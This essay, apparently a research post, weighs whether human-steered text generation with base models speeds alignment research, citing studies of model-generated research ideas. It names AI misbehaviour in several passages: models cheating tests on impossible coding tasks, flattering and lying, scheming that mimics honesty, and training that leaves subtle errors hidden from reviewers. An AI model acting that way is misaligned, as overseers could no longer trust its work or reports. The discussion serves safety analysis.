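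Research on post-training, which changes how a finished base model behaves, is mostly limited by experiments and the labour to run them. Researchers can often think of several ways to make a model less deceptive, but must train models to find out which work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested AI agents on ten alignment failures, including deception, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated audits. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method for reducing deception beat ideas from experienced researchers. The 28 human participants each had at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the relevant failure. Researchers at frontier labs might have done better with more time and resources.

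This result implies that there were better ideas that experts hadn't supplied. In that sense, even post-training is somewhat short of ideas. But the agents could test what they proposed. A person with a brainstorming tool and no way to run experiments would have had much more trouble finding the best method.

Debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems by having them argue opposing sides before a judge, shows that a field can have its main idea and still be far from finished. Africa describes slow progress on debate at Google DeepMind despite a strong team and access to automation. The team ran into obstacles that were hard to foresee, such as juries whose members made correlated judgements, and it needed benchmarks and datasets to improve against. More brainstorming at the start might have anticipated some of these problems, but the team had to run experiments to find out which ones mattered.

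Work on evaluations is limited by both ideas and labour. Africa gives the example of deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Defining it precisely enough to be confident that a test measures it is conceptual work that could benefit from new ideas. Existing tests also take labour to maintain. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* notes that its benchmarks needed curation for each model, because tasks get easier as models become more capable. It also warns that the benchmarks only approximate the misalignment that would matter in actual use, a problem that calls for a better idea of what to measure.

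### Compute and access to models

Alignment researchers outside the large companies also need compute, which a brainstorming tool can't provide. According to *Safety Research & Resources*, the compute cluster run by the Center for AI Safety supported 77 safety papers in 2024. Researchers might have done some of that work without free compute, but the figure suggests that a good deal of alignment research needs more chips than they can easily buy. *Africa* reports that one group was spending millions more on compute for safety research.

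Researchers can reduce these needs by using small models. Africa describes a preference at Anthropic for, say, ten experiments on weak models over one expensive experiment on a large one. Wen and colleagues chose models small enough that each training run took under two hours. But results from small models may not hold for larger ones, so alignment research also needs some near-frontier experiments.

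Access to models is a separate problem. To look inside a model, researchers need its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and companies often keep these private. An outside researcher can study an openly released model, but may miss a failure that appears only in the newest closed ones. In the exchange with Wentworth, Thane Ruthenis suggested that companies might stop selling their best models to the public, or sell them only to large, vetted customers, if the models became too useful for cyberattacks. If progress also sped up, a 90-day delay in getting a model could leave a gap as large as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

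Such a delay would hurt evaluations and interpretability most, because researchers in those fields study the models themselves. Theorists would lose a good assistant but could still study their subject. Human-steered text generation needs neither much compute nor the newest models, so it seems best suited to the people these shortages affect least.

### How much of the field fits the 2023 description

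Kees and janus described alignment research in 2023 as wordy, philosophical and often out of contact with reality, apart from exceptions such as mechanistic interpretability. But Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks much of it resembles ordinary work in biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of evaluating results, while some is more conceptual and harder to evaluate. A reader objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual progress too. The objection is reasonable, but a biologist or someone improving post-training methods can spend years on useful experiments between conceptual advances.

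Other researchers think a large part of alignment research is hard to evaluate. Wen and colleagues say that their chosen problem could be scored by its outcome, "unlike most of today's alignment research". Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues write in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the field involves many "fuzzy tasks" that are hard to supervise. These remarks don't settle whether the 2023 description is right, because a field without a clear score isn't necessarily short of ideas. A researcher reading through a model's conversations for signs of manipulation may have no clear measure of success but still have more hypotheses than time to check them. The 2023 description combines a lack of clear results with a lack of ideas, and only the lack of ideas supports premise 2.

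Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that some researchers now believe current strategies will be enough, which would mean the field needs few new ideas. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. In 2019, prominent AI researchers were still debating whether AI could ever understand human values. Language models have since learned a great deal about values from human writing, without anyone first giving them the formal description that Wentworth wanted.

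That weakens Wentworth's example, since engineering can sometimes get around a gap in theory. But the gap remains, because a system can describe human values accurately and still not act on them. Most leaders in the field also seem to think the danger isn't over. In the February 2026 survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. The respondents had been invited to a summit on existential risk, so they may be more worried than other researchers.

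Premise 2 is therefore true of theory and of the early stage of many other projects, when researchers are deciding what to ask. It is doubtful for most interpretability and post-training work, where people already have more to try than they can finish. The field as a whole is probably more short of ideas than capabilities research is, but the difference is smaller than the 2023 description suggests. Much of that difference lies in the skill of finding questions precise enough to work on and recognising the right one.

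## Does human-steered text generation produce ideas worth testing?

Human-steered text generation helps a field that lacks good questions only if it produces some. People who use Loom and similar programs believe it does, but they can point to few results in alignment research. Controlled studies are more reliable, but they usually have a model write a whole research proposal without human steering, and most of the proposals are about language models.

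### What users report

janus gives the fullest account, in an appendix to *Cyborgism*. janus worked intensively with GPT-3 for about six months, nearly always with base models, and chose each passage from a batch that could hold fewer than five continuations or more than a hundred. Even serious work usually took the form of fiction. janus would put an alignment concept into a story, an instruction manual or a forum thread and let the model develop it. This yielded new ways to frame problems, names for abstractions, and elaborate proposals in the style of Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. janus also had the model play researchers who criticised an idea, and write imaginary comment sections for draft posts.

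janus wrote that GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful" for alignment research, because the model was too weak and direct contributions are hard for anyone. janus also found it too weak to help much with formalising ideas, the step that Africa thinks delays most of one team's agendas.

Whenever janus's collaborator suggested an idea, janus would answer, as a running joke, that GPT had suggested it days or months before, and janus says this was basically true. If so, the model was producing ideas that a working researcher thought worth raising, which is the most encouraging detail. But a tree of 10,000 pages contains so many half-formed suggestions that some will match almost anything a collaborator thinks of later. The matches would be stronger evidence if janus had picked out those suggestions as promising at the time, but janus doesn't say whether that happened.

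janus thought the indirect benefits were much larger. Hours of daily use taught janus how language models behave, and by 2020 janus was writing about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers. Most researchers took notice about two years later. This is the clearest discovery in the account, but it came from watching the model and not from any idea the model wrote down. It is also a way to make models more able, so capabilities research had at least as much to gain from it as alignment research did.

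janus expected the successors to GPT-3, which dates from 2020, to be much more useful. Later reports are few and modest. *Pantheon Interface* describes a program that came out of the same project in July 2024, in which AI characters comment on the user's thoughts as they type. Its makers had no particular use in mind, though they had used it to brainstorm project ideas and think through personal problems. One early user thought the questions the characters considered and dropped were often better than the ones they asked. This favors letting a person choose the questions, but it is only one user's impression.

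Limited access may explain some of the silence. A comment under *The Compleat Cybornaut* quotes OpenAI's terms for the GPT-4 base model, which the company offered only to a limited group of researchers studying alignment or the risks of AI. Few people could therefore try the method with the best base model of 2023, although those who could mostly worked on alignment.

### Experts compare model ideas with their own

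In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran a large blind comparison. They paid 49 natural language processing researchers to write one idea each within ten days. Each idea had to propose a new way to prompt a language model and address one of seven topics, such as coding, factual accuracy or safety.

Si and colleagues had an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, look up relevant papers and write 4,000 short ideas on each of the same topics. The agent removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. Si and colleagues took 49 ideas from this ranking. For a third group, one of the researchers picked 49 of the agent's ideas by hand. A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 experts then reviewed them without knowing where they came from.

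| Average score out of 10 | Experts' ideas | Model's ideas, ranked by the model | Model's ideas, picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The lead in novelty held up in every statistical test Si and colleagues tried. On overall score, only the hand-picked ideas did significantly better than the experts' ideas, and that difference narrowly missed significance when the researchers treated each idea, rather than each review, as one data point.

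The hand-picked group is the study's closest match to human-steered text generation. The person and the model agreed on only 17 of the 49 ideas, and the person's choices scored about half a point higher overall. That difference is roughly twice its standard error, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. The person also chose among finished proposals and couldn't redirect one halfway through, although the ability to do so is supposed to be the main advantage of a program like Loom.

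The experts did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43 percent of their own past ideas. The model's ideas therefore beat good researchers' ordinary ideas. The reviews were also noisy. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half, the two halves agreed 56 percent of the time on which ideas were in the top or bottom quarter, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

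The agent also repeated itself. Of the 4,000 ideas it wrote on a topic, only about 200 were distinct, even though each prompt included the titles of the earlier ideas and an instruction to avoid them. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 4,000 distinct ideas is on average 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 200 is only 2.7 above. Sampling more would have helped very little, because the number of distinct ideas had almost stopped growing.

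### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

A proposal that looks novel may be untried because it doesn't work. To test how ideas hold up in practice, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. Experts had written 19 of the ideas and the model had generated 24, but the researchers didn't know which kind they had. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the results blind.

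| Average score out of 10 | Experts' ideas, before and after | Model's ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The model's ideas lost between one and two points on every measure and ended below the experts' ideas. With each idea counted once, the final differences are too small to be significant in a study of this size, but the model's ideas did fall significantly further than the experts' on all four measures. So the model's lead disappeared, but the study doesn't establish that its ideas were worse than the experts'.

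Si and colleagues found that reviewers noticed weaknesses in the finished projects that they had overlooked in the proposals. Selection may also have contributed, because the agent wrote thousands of ideas and put forward the ones that looked best, while each expert wrote only one. The idea a weak judge picks from many is usually much worse than it looks, and testing reveals this.

This would be a problem for human-steered text generation too, because a person who picks the best-looking continuation twenty times in a row is selecting for appearance each time. The finished text may be far more impressive than it is correct. The risk depends on how well the user can check each step, so it is lower for someone who knows the subject well.

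The study probably put the model's ideas at a disadvantage by letting researchers change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. In ordinary research, people change an idea when they see that it won't work as written, and a person steering a model would do this before the experiments began. The study therefore shows what happens when people carry out a model's ideas faithfully, and a tool that leaves the person in charge could do better.

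The results also come from a field close to capabilities research. Si and colleagues chose prompting because it needs little hardware and a project takes at most three months. Most of the topics concerned making models more accurate or more useful. Only 5 of the 49 ideas in each group of the first study were about safety, as were 6 of the 43 ideas that people carried out. If these studies show that a language model can supply ideas worth testing, they show it mainly for short, low-compute experiments on language models. A finding about prompts for arithmetic is little evidence about whether a model can suggest what kind of mathematical object human values are.

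### What newer models propose

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and its successors write better individual ideas. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared ideas from nine newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with those of human researchers. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. They gave each model the titles and abstracts of those works and asked for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini then sorted all the ideas by the kind of gap they addressed and the kind of method they proposed. It was itself one of the nine models, but its labels agreed well with those of two human judges.

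Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas named a precise mechanism or obstacle as well as the human papers did (2.60 out of 3 against 2.56) and contained slightly less boilerplate. Hardly any were superficial combinations of earlier work. But the models' ideas covered a narrow range. Depending on the model, 47 to 64 percent started from the observation that two bodies of work were disconnected, compared with 12 percent of the human ideas, and 23 to 39 percent proposed combining or unifying existing methods, compared with 5 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the human distribution of starting points, but 35 percent of its ideas would still have to move to another category to match it.

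Some of this difference may come from the task. The models' prompt included a handful of related papers and an instruction to look for gaps across them, which strongly encourages ideas that connect the papers. The human authors had no such prompt, and many of them probably began with a failed experiment or a puzzling result. Their ideas had also survived peer review, while the models' ideas were first attempts. The study therefore probably overstates the difference, but the gap between 12 percent and at least 47 percent is large enough that the prompt may not explain all of it.

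People who brainstorm with a model may well use a prompt like this one, so the bias matters. It might even help alignment theorists. In a 2023 discussion of research tools, one commenter recalled that the inventors of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent should reason when it can't assign exact probabilities, had worked out a lot of mathematics from scratch and later learned that it already existed in another field. A model that keeps proposing connections could have saved them time. But a pre-paradigmatic field also needs people to notice that an accepted concept is wrong or to explain an unexplained failure, and the models suggested such ideas less often than human researchers did.

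### When everyone asks the same model

A narrow range of ideas harms a group more than it harms any one member, who sees only their own result. Doshi and Hauser (2024), cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), reported that generative AI increased individual creativity but made people's combined output less diverse.

Suppose ten researchers working alone pursue ten different ideas, each with a 5 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 40 percent. Now suppose that a model raises each idea's chance to 8 percent but leads the ten researchers to only four different ideas. Each researcher is now more likely to succeed, but the chance that at least one does has fallen to 28 percent.

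Using models from several companies may not fix this. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes an "Artificial Hivemind" in which different models give similar answers to the same open-ended prompt, and *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) notes that even frontier models remain much less varied than people. The loss would be worst for a field that doesn't know which approach is right, because it depends on its members trying different ones. Alignment research fits that description better than capabilities research.

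### Base models and tuned assistants

Enthusiasts have long answered that the sameness comes from tuning and that base models avoid it. West and Potts (2025) tested this in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, using the openly released model Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions of it. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned versions strongly favoured 7, while the base model came much closer to an even spread. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that could see the model's probabilities, the large base model lost 15 more rounds than it won per hundred, compared with 21 for the best tuned version and 50 for the official Llama assistant.

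They also held small poetry contests on four everyday topics, in which people compared poems from the base model and two tuned versions. The base model's poem was the most original every time but never the most pleasant. People's overall preferences were somewhat related to pleasantness but not to originality. A method that depends on people choosing may therefore lose the originality that made the base model attractive if users simply pick the passages they like best.

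Poems and random numbers are very different from research, and greater variety lowers quality. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per prompt from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model and from its tuned version. About eight of the base model's ten answers differed in meaning, compared with fewer than three of the tuned version's. But another model graded the answers for quality and gave the tuned version an average score of 7.62 and the base model only 1.28.

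Whether a base model or a tuned model is better for brainstorming depends on how well the person choosing can judge ideas. Suppose a hundred samples from a base model contain a hundred different ideas, and a hundred from a tuned model contain only ten, but the tuned model's ideas are on average one standard deviation better. A perfect judge does equally well with either, because the best of the base model's hundred ideas is 2.5 standard deviations above the base model's average, and the best of the tuned model's ten is 1 + 1.5 above it. A judge whose ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with true quality gets an idea 0.75 standard deviations above that average from the base model and almost 1.5 above it from the tuned one. Poor judges get the full benefit of a higher average but only a fraction of the benefit of variety. So base models suit people who can recognise a good idea quickly, and a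 researcher who can't is probably better off with a tuned model. This is a problem for alignment research, where recognising good ideas is often the hard part.

### Getting the variety back

Researchers now understand more about why tuned models repeat themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, traced part of the problem to the people whose ratings companies use in tuning. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and found that the raters still preferred the more familiar-sounding text. A model that learns from such ratings becomes more likely to write what was already typical. Among answers of equal merit, the tuned model's probabilities become

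tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the weight raters give to familiarity and β is how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, which favours common answers. Suppose a base model offers three equally good ideas with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. If γ is 4, the tuned model offers them with probabilities of 87, 11 and 2 percent.

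The tuned model may still contain the less common ideas. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes evidence that tuned models collapse to one answer when asked for a random draw, though they can correctly describe the range of answers they should be drawing from. Zhang and colleagues use this by asking for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer five times. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. The gains were larger for more capable models.

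Even the probabilities may be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers in one list worked about as well without them, and sometimes better. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage was 93 percent from a plain list and 87 percent when it had to add probabilities. A small Llama model's coverage was about one point higher with probabilities.

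Wang and colleagues wrote a program that switches between a base model and its tuned version from word to word, for example by using the base model wherever that model gives several continuations a substantial probability. This improved the combination of variety and quality by 21 percent over the best earlier methods that need no retraining. The method resembles Reynolds and McDonell's advice to branch only where the probability is spread out, except that the program does the branching.

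These methods haven't solved the problem. *PRISM* (2026), from October, still describes repeated samples from tuned models returning to the same few approaches, which makes rare but better answers harder to find. It proposes another round of training to restore the variety. But the methods do weaken the case for base models in particular. Someone who wants twenty different ideas can ask an ordinary assistant for twenty, then for twenty more that share none of their assumptions. That takes no special program or skill, so it is as easy for a capabilities researcher as for an alignment researcher.

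### The case against weak tools

Wentworth argued in 2023 that tools of this kind would do little for alignment. The main complaint was that most of the people building them had almost no experience of the hard problems, such as deception or the risk that an AI system will pursue whatever its developers measure, and so built tools for the wrong tasks. Wentworth could code an experiment in hours or days but needed weeks or months to work out which experiment would be useful. Theorem-proving software was only occasionally useful, because it could show that a definition failed but not how close it was to working.

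Wentworth was most critical of brainstorming programs because he thought the field already had plenty of random ideas. A solution to a hard problem has to satisfy many constraints at once, and almost all random ideas violate some of them. If a good idea must meet 20 independent constraints, and a random idea has an even chance of meeting each, only about one in a million random ideas will meet them all.

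The arithmetic is right for ideas generated all at once, but human-steered text generation builds them in stages. If a person can deal with one constraint per stage and requests eight continuations each time, the chance that at least one meets the next constraint is over 99 percent. Twenty stages then succeed 92 percent of the time and take only 160 continuations. This works only if later choices don't undo earlier ones, and if the person knows the constraints and can see at a glance whether a paragraph meets them. Few people have that knowledge. Wentworth put the number with more than a couple of years' experience of the central problems in the low dozens. The method could multiply what those people do, but it offers much less to a newcomer.

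Wentworth thought tools like search engines could plausibly give a twofold boost, or 5- to 10-fold on the optimistic end. These figures are guesses about cognitive tools in general, not brainstorming, and they refer to the slowest steps of research on hard problems. The gains are also limited because the important thinking still has to go through a person. One developer in the discussion was aiming for at least tenfold. Another commenter couldn't think of any product that had clearly tripled the pace of research, and suggested a test that few tools pass: would you get more done in nine hours without the tool or in three hours with it? A sceptic in the comments on *Cyborgism* applied Amdahl's law to the human half of the partnership and said that even a 50 percent gain would be very surprising.

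The best reply to Wentworth came from a commenter who accepted that the field had plenty of ideas but said they were too similar. If alignment is pre-paradigmatic, the commenter argued, nobody knows what the right idea will look like and most existing ones probably won't work, so the field needs stranger ideas, not merely more of them. But when the commenter asked ChatGPT for unusual business ideas, it produced slightly wacky versions of existing ones. Wentworth agreed that the model failed to produce even new bad ideas. Wentworth also denied preferring existing approaches to new ones, and wanted researchers who understood the constraints, ideally with programmes of their own.

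Studies published since then partly support both of them. Experts rated a model's ideas as more novel than their colleagues', so the complaint that models can't produce anything new is out of date. But an idea can be new to its reviewers and still belong to a familiar type, as many ideas in Chen and colleagues' comparison did. More new ways to connect existing papers wouldn't give the field the strangeness the commenter wanted.

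Another commenter defended brainstorming on different grounds. People tend to keep thinking in the same direction, and a model's half-relevant remarks can divert them, after which they may find a better idea themselves. On this account, the model's own ideas don't have to be worth testing, because the person still does the work and the model is a cheap, tireless substitute for a talkative colleague. The commenter also warned that a researcher who takes the text too seriously may start to prefer ideas that sound right over ideas that work.

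This fits janus's experience, where the indirect benefits outweighed the direct ones. Neither study by Si and colleagues could have detected this, because both scored what the model wrote, not what it led people to think of. A suitable trial would randomly assign researchers to brainstorm alone, with an assistant or with a program like Loom, and then have other people carry out the resulting ideas. It needn't be very expensive, since 43 projects and their reviews cost about $123,000 in fees at the rates Si and colleagues paid. The trial would answer the question for prompting, where 100 hours of work shows whether an idea was any good, but nobody knows what those 100 hours of work should be for a new concept in alignment theory.

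## Which field can tell good ideas from bad ones?

Premise 4 requires that researchers in each field can tell good ideas from bad ones. An alignment theorist who proposes a new definition of agency has no experiment to test it with, and may be no surer of it ten years later. If alignment researchers can't tell which ideas are good, a tool that helps them write more ideas will mostly add to the number they argue about.

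### Scores, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a score, such as how well a model predicts internet text. Ordinary experimental science has no single score. Biologists ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether an explanation fits the rest of the data and what else it predicts. They still tend to reach agreement, because experiments rule out many wrong ideas and people are fairly good at checking mathematics. Agreement is harder in sciences that can rely less on experiments or mathematics. Economists, for instance, often can't run controlled experiments and must rely on whatever data exist.

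In conceptual research, people can only think about a claim and argue over it. They can't check their conclusions against results, at least not before they have to act. Carlsmith gives philosophy, speculation about the future and some political debates as the clearest cases, and considers humanity's record in them fairly weak.

An idea belongs in this category if there is no way to test it, regardless of how much thought it took. Relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but physicists could check its predictions, so it counts as experimental science. An idea can change category. Researchers discussed deceptive alignment for years with nothing to test it on, but they can now test some of their hypotheses on real models.

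Both fields do more than one kind of work. Capabilities researchers have many scores to improve, but they also interpret puzzling results and decide which experiment should get compute next. Alignment researchers can measure how often a model flatters its users or cheats on a task, and they run many ordinary experiments. In one, they trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then misbehaved in unrelated ways. Carlsmith thinks such experimenters are better placed than biologists, since they can inspect and alter any part of a neural network and repeat experiments at computer speed. The doubtful part of alignment research is conceptual work, such as defining what an agent is, working out how a system might come to threaten people, or judging whether a body of evidence shows that a system is safe.

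One reader called the three categories a distraction because what matters is how easily people can verify progress, which varies by degree. Carlsmith accepted this but still wanted to keep track of what makes progress easy to verify, mainly experiments and formal methods. The two positions hardly differ in substance.

The same reader made a more useful point about how sciences get rid of bad ideas. Some people can judge an idea early, from hints, by asking whether it is plausible and consistent with everything else they know. Others change their minds only when the evidence is overwhelming. A geologist with seven independent lines of evidence for plate tectonics can go to the middle of the Atlantic and collect an eighth. A philosopher with a correct argument can't go and collect more evidence for it, so bad ideas survive in philosophy, and the people who hold them can rise in the profession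 and hire others who agree.

So premise 4 could be true of a person but not of that person's field. A theorist with excellent judgement might steer a language model to a valuable concept. Colleagues without that judgement would see one more confidently worded proposal, and couldn't tell it from one that someone with poor judgement had produced with the same model.

### Revenue, benchmarks and retries

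Another reader of the essay argued that capabilities research has a check that alignment research can never have. However confused its researchers get, a company can eventually see whether its AI makes money, and a society can see whether AI leads it to produce more chips and electricity. People can evaluate alignment only by fallible human judgement. Capabilities researchers can also recover from most failures, such as a bad training run, by spending more time and money to start again. A mistaken belief that a powerful system is safe may leave nobody able to try again. Carlsmith broadly agreed, and thought it very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate.

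A member of the alignment team at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that there is often a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but may kill them, while a test in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in the body. The trade-off is mild for AI that is meant to be economically useful. A developer can score a system on how well it trades with imaginary money, then with real money, and then on how much it raises the value of a whole company. Each test is riskier than the last, but the developer could usually still learn from a failure in the riskiest one. Even tasks that look impossible to score, such as writing a good document about company culture, eventually affect profits.

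Alignment ideas can't be tested directly on the most capable systems, because nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence and then fix the design after a catastrophe. The safe substitutes are indirect, and some are questionable. For example, training a system to produce work that human judges think is good alignment research may teach it only to produce work that looks good.

This asymmetry is real, but capabilities researchers are worse at judging individual ideas than it suggests. If a company releases a model with 50 changes and its revenue doubles, it learns that the changes were good overall, but not which ones helped and which did harm. It needs benchmarks and small training runs to find that out, and these can mislead. Researchers in such fields also don't seem especially good at recognising promising proposals by reading them. In Si and colleagues' first study, expert reviewers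 agreed on the best and worst ideas only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

Capabilities researchers are better at finding out which ideas are good, but they need compute to do it, so a shortage of compute also limits how many ideas they can check. A conceptual alignment researcher instead needs time from the few people whose judgment is useful. Human-steered text generation doesn't reduce the compute or expert time these checks require. But over the years, the two kinds of check affect researchers' own judgment very differently. Someone who runs 200 experiments a year gets 200 corrections to their intuitions, so they should gradually get better at choosing among a model's suggestions before testing any of them, while a theorist may get no corrections at all.

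The asymmetry is less serious the more researchers can learn from one generation of AI systems about the next. They get direct feedback about the models people use now, which cheat, flatter and lie where users can see it. One commenter on the institute's note was reassured that AI progress has been fast but continuous, with shorter gaps between releases. If each model resembles the last, researchers should discover a mistaken theory while the damage is still small.

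Small gaps add up, though. If each release had a 2 percent chance of being the point where lessons from earlier models stopped applying, the chance of this happening at least once in 20 releases would be 33 percent. Scheming, in which a model pursues an aim and works to conceal it, also gives poor feedback even when it is present, because the model will try to look exactly like one that isn't scheming.

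### How honest systems could mislead

Bowkis and colleagues, also at the AI Security Institute, argue that even if no model is scheming, AI systems doing alignment research could lead people to conclude that a dangerous system is safe.

Bowkis and colleagues start by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts can reliably tell whether someone has done a crisp task correctly, such as writing a proof or the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, but it can still be easy to judge. Almost everyone recognises a picture of a bus, though nobody can state exactly what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is also systematically wrong, which they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.

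One example is deciding what a measurement means. Researchers can't directly observe whether a future system would behave well when it had the power to do harm, so they study weaker models, honesty tests and patterns inside the network, and must judge how far the results apply to the future system. Another example is steering a body of research, which means deciding which directions deserve effort and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Someone using a program like Loom does something similar on a small scale each time they keep one branch and drop the rest.

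Bowkis and colleagues' first concern is that training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an AI system makes 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90 percent, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 10 percent. The reviewers catch 100 errors and miss 100. Training then cuts the obvious errors by 90 percent and the subtle ones by 10 percent. Now the reviewers catch only 18 errors, so the system seems to have improved by 82 percent, but they still miss 82, which is only 18 percent fewer than before. The work has improved, but people's confidence in it would probably rise much more than the improvement justifies.

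Research can also mislead when every paper is sound. Suppose ten papers each report evidence that a new system isn't scheming, and each result is twice as likely if the system is honest as if it is scheming. A reader who initially thought the two equally likely, and treated the papers as independent, would put the chance of scheming at about 0.1 percent (1 in 1,025). But all ten may rely on the same theory of how models acquire their character. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers would have reported the same results whether the system was honest or scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9 percent. The reader's mistake is to treat papers that share an assumption as independent evidence. Papers by AI systems may be especially prone to this problem because many copies of one model do the work, with the same training and blind spots.

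Sciences make mistakes like these too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an invisible medium, the aether, carried light, and they gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Physics could safely take decades to correct this mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't, because people might release a system based on a false assessment before further research exposed the error.

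Bowkis and colleagues offer little evidence of how often hidden errors occur, though such evidence would be hard to collect. The failures they cite show that training doesn't reliably produce honest work, but people caught most of them. For example, when given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, a model from April 2026, tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that alignment research by humans contains undetected errors, and claim only that errors in research by AI will be harder to find.

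Some of their reasons apply less to human-steered text generation than to automated research. A person who reads every paragraph before requesting the next won't face thousands of papers at once, or an argument in concepts no human can follow. Selection for appearance still applies, because a user who discards every continuation with a visible flaw keeps those with invisible ones. One assumption can also still be counted many times, if a dozen theorists reach the same conclusion with help from the same model and take their agreement as confirmation.

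### Is evaluating easier than generating?

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, is more hopeful because he thinks evaluating work is generally easier than generating it. People can therefore supervise AI systems on tasks they couldn't do equally well themselves. The clearest examples come from computing. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but multiplying 89 by 97 to confirm the answer is quick.

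Leike's principle can hold for fuzzy tasks as well as crisp ones, a distinction that Bowkis and colleagues take from Leike. For example, a reviewer can spend an afternoon reading a paper that took its authors a year, and will often notice a serious problem.

But the principle compares two tasks within one field, and premise 4 also depends on a comparison between fields. Suppose a good idea takes 90 days to generate and nine days to evaluate. A tool that generated ideas instantly would make the whole process 11 times faster. If evaluation took 60 days, it would still be easier than generation, but the same tool would make the process only 2.5 times faster. In conceptual work, evaluation may well take longer than 60 days, because researchers often have to try using a concept for years to learn how good it is.

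The history of alignment research suggests that the field has trouble telling good ideas from bad ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on the subject, has pointed out that effective altruists, a community that funds much of the field, spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano. He considers both himself and Christiano honest. If experts and funders couldn't settle that dispute with two honest humans to question, they will struggle to judge arguments from a language model. This is only one dispute, and an unusually broad one, but it concerned the question the field most needed to answer.

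John Wentworth found a subtler limit when asking language models whether a theory is missing an important concept. Wentworth can usually check a concept that the model names as missing, but can't check an answer that the theory looks good, and has sometimes received that answer about theories that contained a basic confusion. Carlsmith answered that capabilities research has a similar problem. A lab that asks an AI system for a better network design can test the design it gets, but can't confirm that the system didn't overlook a better one. Someone else in the discussion suggested a lower bar, that the AI should miss no more than a human researcher would.

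Carlsmith's comparison works for finding improvements, because a lab with a 10 percent better design is better off even if a 20 percent better one exists. The comparison works less well for a safety argument, where a single overlooked consideration can make the conclusion false.

Wentworth's observation is partly encouraging for the use of models as brainstorming tools. A theorist can use the model to produce objections, each claiming that something specific is wrong, and can discard the poor ones with little effort. janus used GPT-3 this way. But the theorist should give almost no weight to a model's praise.

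Readers of generated text also lose evidence they normally get from how a text was produced. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it, and most judgements mix the two. Ten careful pages from a colleague suggest that the colleague spent weeks on the problem and believes the result. If a base model wrote them, the same care is much weaker evidence, because the model can easily imitate how such documents usually read. A user who steered the text line by line knows more about where it came from than colleagues who receive only the finished argument.

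### When dead ends go faster

In 2022, a commenter on an essay by janus about the nature of language models explained how poor judgement could make a useful tool harmful. Suppose human-steered text generation makes alignment research ten times faster in directions that look promising but lead nowhere, and twice as fast in directions that lead to solutions. In principle the field should still gain, because it could finish the easy-looking work sooner and spend the time saved on the harder directions.

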